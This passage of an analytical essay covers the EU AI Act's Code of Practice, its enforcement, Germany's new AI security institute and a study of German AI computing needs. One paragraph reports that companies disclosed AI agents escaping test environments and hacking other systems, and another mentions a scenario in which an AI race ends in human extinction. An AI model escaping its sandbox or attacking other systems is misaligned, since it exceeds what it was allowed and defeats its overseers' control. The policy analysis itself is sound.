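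Mistral and Aleph Alpha were also among the first 26 signatories. Both had feared excessive regulation two years earlier, so their signatures are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the final rules were bearable for European firms. The Safety and Security chapter places no demands on a company with no model in the upper group, and by 2025 the Act was already law whether they signed or not.

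Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't tell them to forecast when their models will reach the next level of danger, as the Code does. The drafters would presumably reply that a duty to assess risks means little until someone spells out how. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, since the Code gives signatories a way to comply that the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as adequate, while Meta has to find its own.

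A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, which answers Hacker's objection to the 2023 self-regulation plan. Under that plan, a company could have avoided most of the rules by leaving the code. Now a company that refuses loses only some advantages. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and concentrates on whether they follow the Code, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit for that part. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law.

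### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them for new models only since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

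The first major cases may involve companies that signed the Code. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Signing the Code evidently didn't prevent these incidents, but the Code's emphasis on tracking and reporting incidents may have made the companies more likely to disclose them.

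The cases could also show that the Code covers more than the law behind it. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and that the Commission therefore has no authority over tests inside a company, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Samwald and colleagues wrote the chapter to cover the whole life of a model, expressly including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, Anthropic and OpenAI could have broken promises they made in the Code without facing any penalty.

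## His case for German state expertise and computing capacity

A government needs people who understand AI if it wants to enforce rules such as the AI Act. In their October 2024 article, Privitera and Leicht wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, recruiting top technical staff and consulting experts from industry and science in special committees. They argued that Germany showed "far too little of this determination", even though it still had to put the Act into practice.

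### The proposal for an AI security institute

Five months later, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, by Privitera's colleagues Fox and Leicht (2025), called for a German AI security institute. Privitera did not sign the article, so its details are evidence of KIRA's position rather than his own. KIRA sent it to the Chancellery and three ministries on the day it appeared, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

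The institute would have at most three tasks:

1. spotting new trends in AI early and working out what they mean for policy
2. advising the federal government on AI and national security
3. doing technical research on threats to national security that involve AI.

It would not write new rules or study AI's effects on society in general. Fox and Leicht worried that the United States and China were treating AI as a military technology while Germany was not even a likely partner in joint defence projects. Without its own experts, Germany would have to hope that the British or American institute passed on important findings in time. Those institutes would also want someone in Berlin who could understand what they sent.

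Fox and Leicht based their proposal on Britain, whose institute had grown to more than 100 staff since 2023 and was testing leading AI models before release. For Germany, they suggested a federally owned company like SPRIND, the state agency that funds high-risk innovation, because an ordinary authority would hire too slowly. They used Britain's planned spending, which they put at about €60 million a year, as a benchmark for the budget.

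Fox and Leicht reject the objection that Germany already has access to such expertise through the EU's AI Office. They argue that the office has no mandate for national security, and that companies will confide more readily in an adviser than in a regulator. They make a similar argument about the Federal Network Agency, which supervises the German market under the AI Act.

The point about the mandate is strong, since national security remains a matter for each member state. The point about trust is plausible, but an institute that can't punish companies can't compel a developer to show it an unreleased model. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, recent reporting suggests that even the British institute may struggle to get such access.

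### What Germany has set up

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads, decided to found an AI safety institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) describes its purpose as pooling the state's capacity to analyse the abilities and risks of modern AI models. The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), and on 31 August the government announced that it would start in Berlin.

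For now it is a "virtual" institute that draws on existing staff at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. So KIRA got the institute and the purely advisory role it had asked for, but not the state-owned company or the separation from the Federal Network Agency.

Pralle and colleagues explain that without that separation, developers might not tell the institute about weaknesses in their models. Even if a developer did so in confidence, the Federal Network Agency could use the information to ask the European Commission to take action against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two authorities, and nothing about particular companies. This would help, though developers may still doubt that the institute will keep their information confidential while the same authorities provide its staff.

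Pay is the other practical problem. German law normally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. KIRA wants an exemption and, later, access to classified material. Bitkom also asks for both in *AI Security Institute* (2026). A state-owned company would not get the exemption automatically. SPRIND can pay more because parliament passed a special law for it, which also lets it carry over 30 per cent of its yearly federal funding into later years. The legal form KIRA recommends would therefore need a similar law to be of much use.

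The German institute's budget is also undecided, with proposals ranging from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. The British institute has £66 million, which is closer to the higher figure, so KIRA's benchmark now looks a little low. On 27 October 2026 the German government still had no concrete plans for its institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

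There is also a dispute about what the institute should study. Bitkom wants it to focus on new risks that the most advanced models pose to Germany's security and sovereignty. Researchers at DFKI, the AI research centre, want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

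KIRA agrees with Bitkom on this. The DFKI researchers can point to the international report's finding that the evidence of harm is strongest for everyday uses of AI. But other German authorities already deal with many of those uses, whereas very few people in the German state can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. That seems a good reason for the institute to start with a narrow focus. The government says it will broaden the institute's work in a second phase but has not said exactly how far, which may not help developers that want to know what kind of body they are dealing with.

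### How much computing capacity Germany needs

For KIRA's other German project, Privitera co-wrote *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera, 2025), which estimates how much AI computing capacity Germany will need by the end of 2028. His co-author Monika Schnitzer is an economist in Munich who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government. According to the Lobbyregister's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026), KIRA submitted the study to the digital ministry's consultation on a national data centre strategy in September 2025. It published the study the following month.

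The authors measure capacity in "H100 equivalents", each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They find that Germany has less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. This figure comes from a database that covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, though they consider it representative. If companies and research centres build everything they have announced, Germany will reach at most 225,000 H100 equivalents within two or three years.

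Fox and colleagues then describe three strategies. In the first, Germany runs foreign AI models in key sectors and trains only specialised models of its own. In the second, it uses AI throughout the economy and public administration. In the third, it also trains general-purpose models that can compete with the world's best.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents by end of 2028 | 850,000 | 3.4 million | 6 million |
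| Electrical power | 0.8 GW | 3.4 GW | 5.9 GW |
| Share of world capacity | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Federal funding, including wider support for AI | low tens of billions of euros | mid tens of billions | low hundreds of billions |

Based on the shares in the table, even the second strategy, with about 15 times the capacity Germany has planned, would at best keep Germany's share of the world total at about its current level.

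The authors reach the first two figures as follows:

1. They start from 1.6 gigawatts, the power of the German data centres that were suitable for AI in 2025.
2. They let demand grow by 27 per cent a year, a rate from a model that the consultancy McKinsey built for the British government. Four years of growth give about 4.2 gigawatts (1.6 × 1.27⁴).
3. They convert this into chips. An Nvidia B200, the successor to the H100, needs about 2.2 kilowatts once they include other hardware and cooling. So 4.2 gigawatts would run 1.9 million of them, or 4.3 million H100 equivalents.
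4. They assume that Germany would meet 20 per cent of this demand at home under Strategy 1, and 80 per cent under Strategy 2.

The first step is the most doubtful. The 1.6 gigawatts include data centres that could house AI chips but may be used for other work. By the study's own figures, the world has about 10 million H100 equivalents, so Germany's share is below 200,000, which would need only about 0.3 gigawatts. From that base, with the same growth, demand would reach about 0.8 gigawatts in 2028. Strategy 1 would then cover all of Germany's needs instead of a fifth.

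That would be too low, because Germans also use a lot of AI that runs on computers abroad. The growth rate may be too low as well. The authors expect the world's chip production to grow by 65 per cent a year, and if German demand grew that fast from 0.3 gigawatts, it would reach about 2.3 gigawatts. That is little more than half of their estimate, but nearly three times what Strategy 1 would provide. The case for building much more than Germany has planned therefore holds even after a fairly harsh correction, but the exact targets don't deserve much confidence.

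For Strategy 3, Fox and colleagues estimate the computing power needed to train a leading model at the end of 2028. They assume that this requirement keeps growing between 3.5-fold and fourfold a year, and arrive at 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^28 operations. A 258-day training run would then occupy 1.7 to 2.6 million H100 equivalents. Adding the chips to run the model for its users brings the total to between 2.5 and 9.5 million, and the 6 million in the table is the midpoint. The lower end is below the 3.4 million of Strategy 2, although Strategy 3 is supposed to include everything in Strategy 2.

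The training estimate now looks high. Jared Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Fourfold annual growth from 10^26 would give 1.6 × 10^27 by 2028, about a tenth of the study's lower figure. Training at that scale would occupy fewer than 200,000 H100 equivalents. Other companies may use much more, and developers also need chips for experiments before the final run. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the argument for 6 million chips would have to depend much more on running models than on training them.

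### Is one gigafactory enough?

The German government wants at least one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Julia Hess argued in the title of a guest article for SZ Dossier in May 2025 that one gigafactory was enough for now and that prudence was better than thinking big. Fox and colleagues cite her article only for its estimate that a gigafactory would cost €6–8 billion, rather than the €3–5 billion the EU expected. But they do answer critics who consider even one gigafactory oversized, arguing that the risk of building too much is small even if Germany speeds up considerably.

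Their main evidence is how small a gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would be. It would supply about 12 per cent of the computing capacity needed for Strategy 1, 3 per cent for Strategy 2 and under 2 per cent for Strategy 3. It would also be at most one-fiftieth the size of the largest data centres that other countries have announced.

This comparison is unfair to the gigafactory, because nobody planning one for 2027 or later would fill it with H100s, which are already an old model. With B200s, each worth 2.27 H100s by the paper's conversion, it would supply 27 per cent of the computing capacity needed for Strategy 1. With 100,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, each worth about 5.9 H100s based on an estimate mentioned in the paper, it would supply about 70 per cent of the capacity for Strategy 1 and 17 per cent for Strategy 2. So Hess's position is reasonable if Germany only wants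 to use AI in key sectors, but much less so if it wants to use AI everywhere.

The EU has since become more ambitious. In October 2025 it planned up to five gigafactories. By November 2026 it planned seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is about €4.3 billion each, so officials still seem to expect lower costs than Hess does. Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. Seven gigafactories full of Rubin chips would provide less than 2 per cent of the capacity that Fox and colleagues project for the end of 2028, so meeting that target would require many more data centres.

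The falling cost of AI is a better reason for doubt. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. A company doing the same work with AI in 2028 as in 2026 may need only a small fraction of the computing power, which could leave an expensive data centre half empty.

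Fox and colleagues discuss this objection in connection with DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025. They reply that such savings were nothing new, and that whoever has more computing power can still train better models and use them more. So far the big American companies have acted as if they agreed. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites a Bloomberg count in which five of them had committed that sum to future spending, mostly related to data centres. They could all be wrong, but falling prices have evidently not persuaded them to stop. Germany faces a different risk because it has few AI companies to use the capacity. Fox and colleagues admit that without more of them, Germany could end up with expensive data centres that it can't fully use.

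Energy may be the hardest obstacle. At full load all year, the data centres of Strategy 3 would use about 52 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of Germany's electricity consumption. Permits often take two years or more, and connecting a new data centre to the grid can take up to seven, compared with one to three in the United States. A project that started when the study came out could easily be unfinished at the end of 2028. The study proposes cheaper electricity, power plants built by the data centre operators, and special zones in which a project counts as approved unless the authority objects within three to six months. It also suggests putting some of the data centres in EU countries with more or cheaper energy, which would probably be the quickest solution but would bring less investment to Germany.

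### The sovereign minimum and security

Whatever strategy Germany chooses, Fox and colleagues want it to have at least 200,000 H100 equivalents by 2028 in "sovereign" data centres, meaning ones in Germany or elsewhere in the EU with a European operator. The chips can come from anywhere, since they don't expect Europe to make competitive ones in the next few years. This capacity is for uses such as power grids, where a foreign government or company should not be able to cut off Germany's access, and for work with sensitive data that they should not be able to read.

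They don't derive the number, and they say the exact need is hard to determine. Still, it is the most modest of their targets and probably the best founded, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of demand across the whole economy. A single gigafactory with new chips and a European operator would meet it.

They also want better protection for data centres that run leading models or serve critical infrastructure. Thieves who copied a model's parameters could use its abilities for military purposes, and other countries might forbid the use of their leading models in German data centres that were not secure. Fox and colleagues recommend the two highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, which are meant to protect against attacks by states. No data centre in the world met them in 2025. They therefore ask the government to pay for research and pilot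 projects, and to have its own security experts work closely with private operators.

### More capacity and the risks of AI

Privitera led two reports on the dangers of AI, and he also wants Germany to build much more of the computing capacity that AI runs on. The study never directly addresses whether this would make AI more dangerous. It comes closest with the claim that Germany would develop its own leading models according to its own standards of safety and values. It also presents the security measures as part of the expansion from the beginning.

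There is little conflict for the first two strategies. Germany would mostly run models already built by foreign companies, which would probably build them anyway. Relying on AI in power grids and hospitals creates its own risks wherever the computers are, and well-protected data centres in Germany should reduce some of them.

Strategy 3 is harder to reconcile with Privitera's other work, because it would add another competitor at the frontier. Fox and colleagues write that AI might match human cognitive abilities before the end of the decade and then improve itself until it surpasses people in every respect. They cite *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, a race between countries leads to human extinction. Fox and colleagues instead conclude that in such a future only Strategy 3 would keep Germany sovereign and competitive. They do not discuss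 losing control of the AI, or whether a government building data centres at "warp speed" would take the time to test what it trains in them.

A German developer would have to obey the AI Act, and a country with leading models of its own might have more say over international safety rules. The 2023 TIME essay also argued that progress and safety can go together. But these points are a defence only if Germany is more careful than its competitors while trying to catch up, and the study gives no reason to expect that. Fox and colleagues don't formally choose between the strategies, though they call the third the more robust one. In their security recommendations, they assign work to the BSI and Germany's cybersecurity research agency, but not to the AI security institute that KIRA had proposed seven months earlier, which could have tested the German models.
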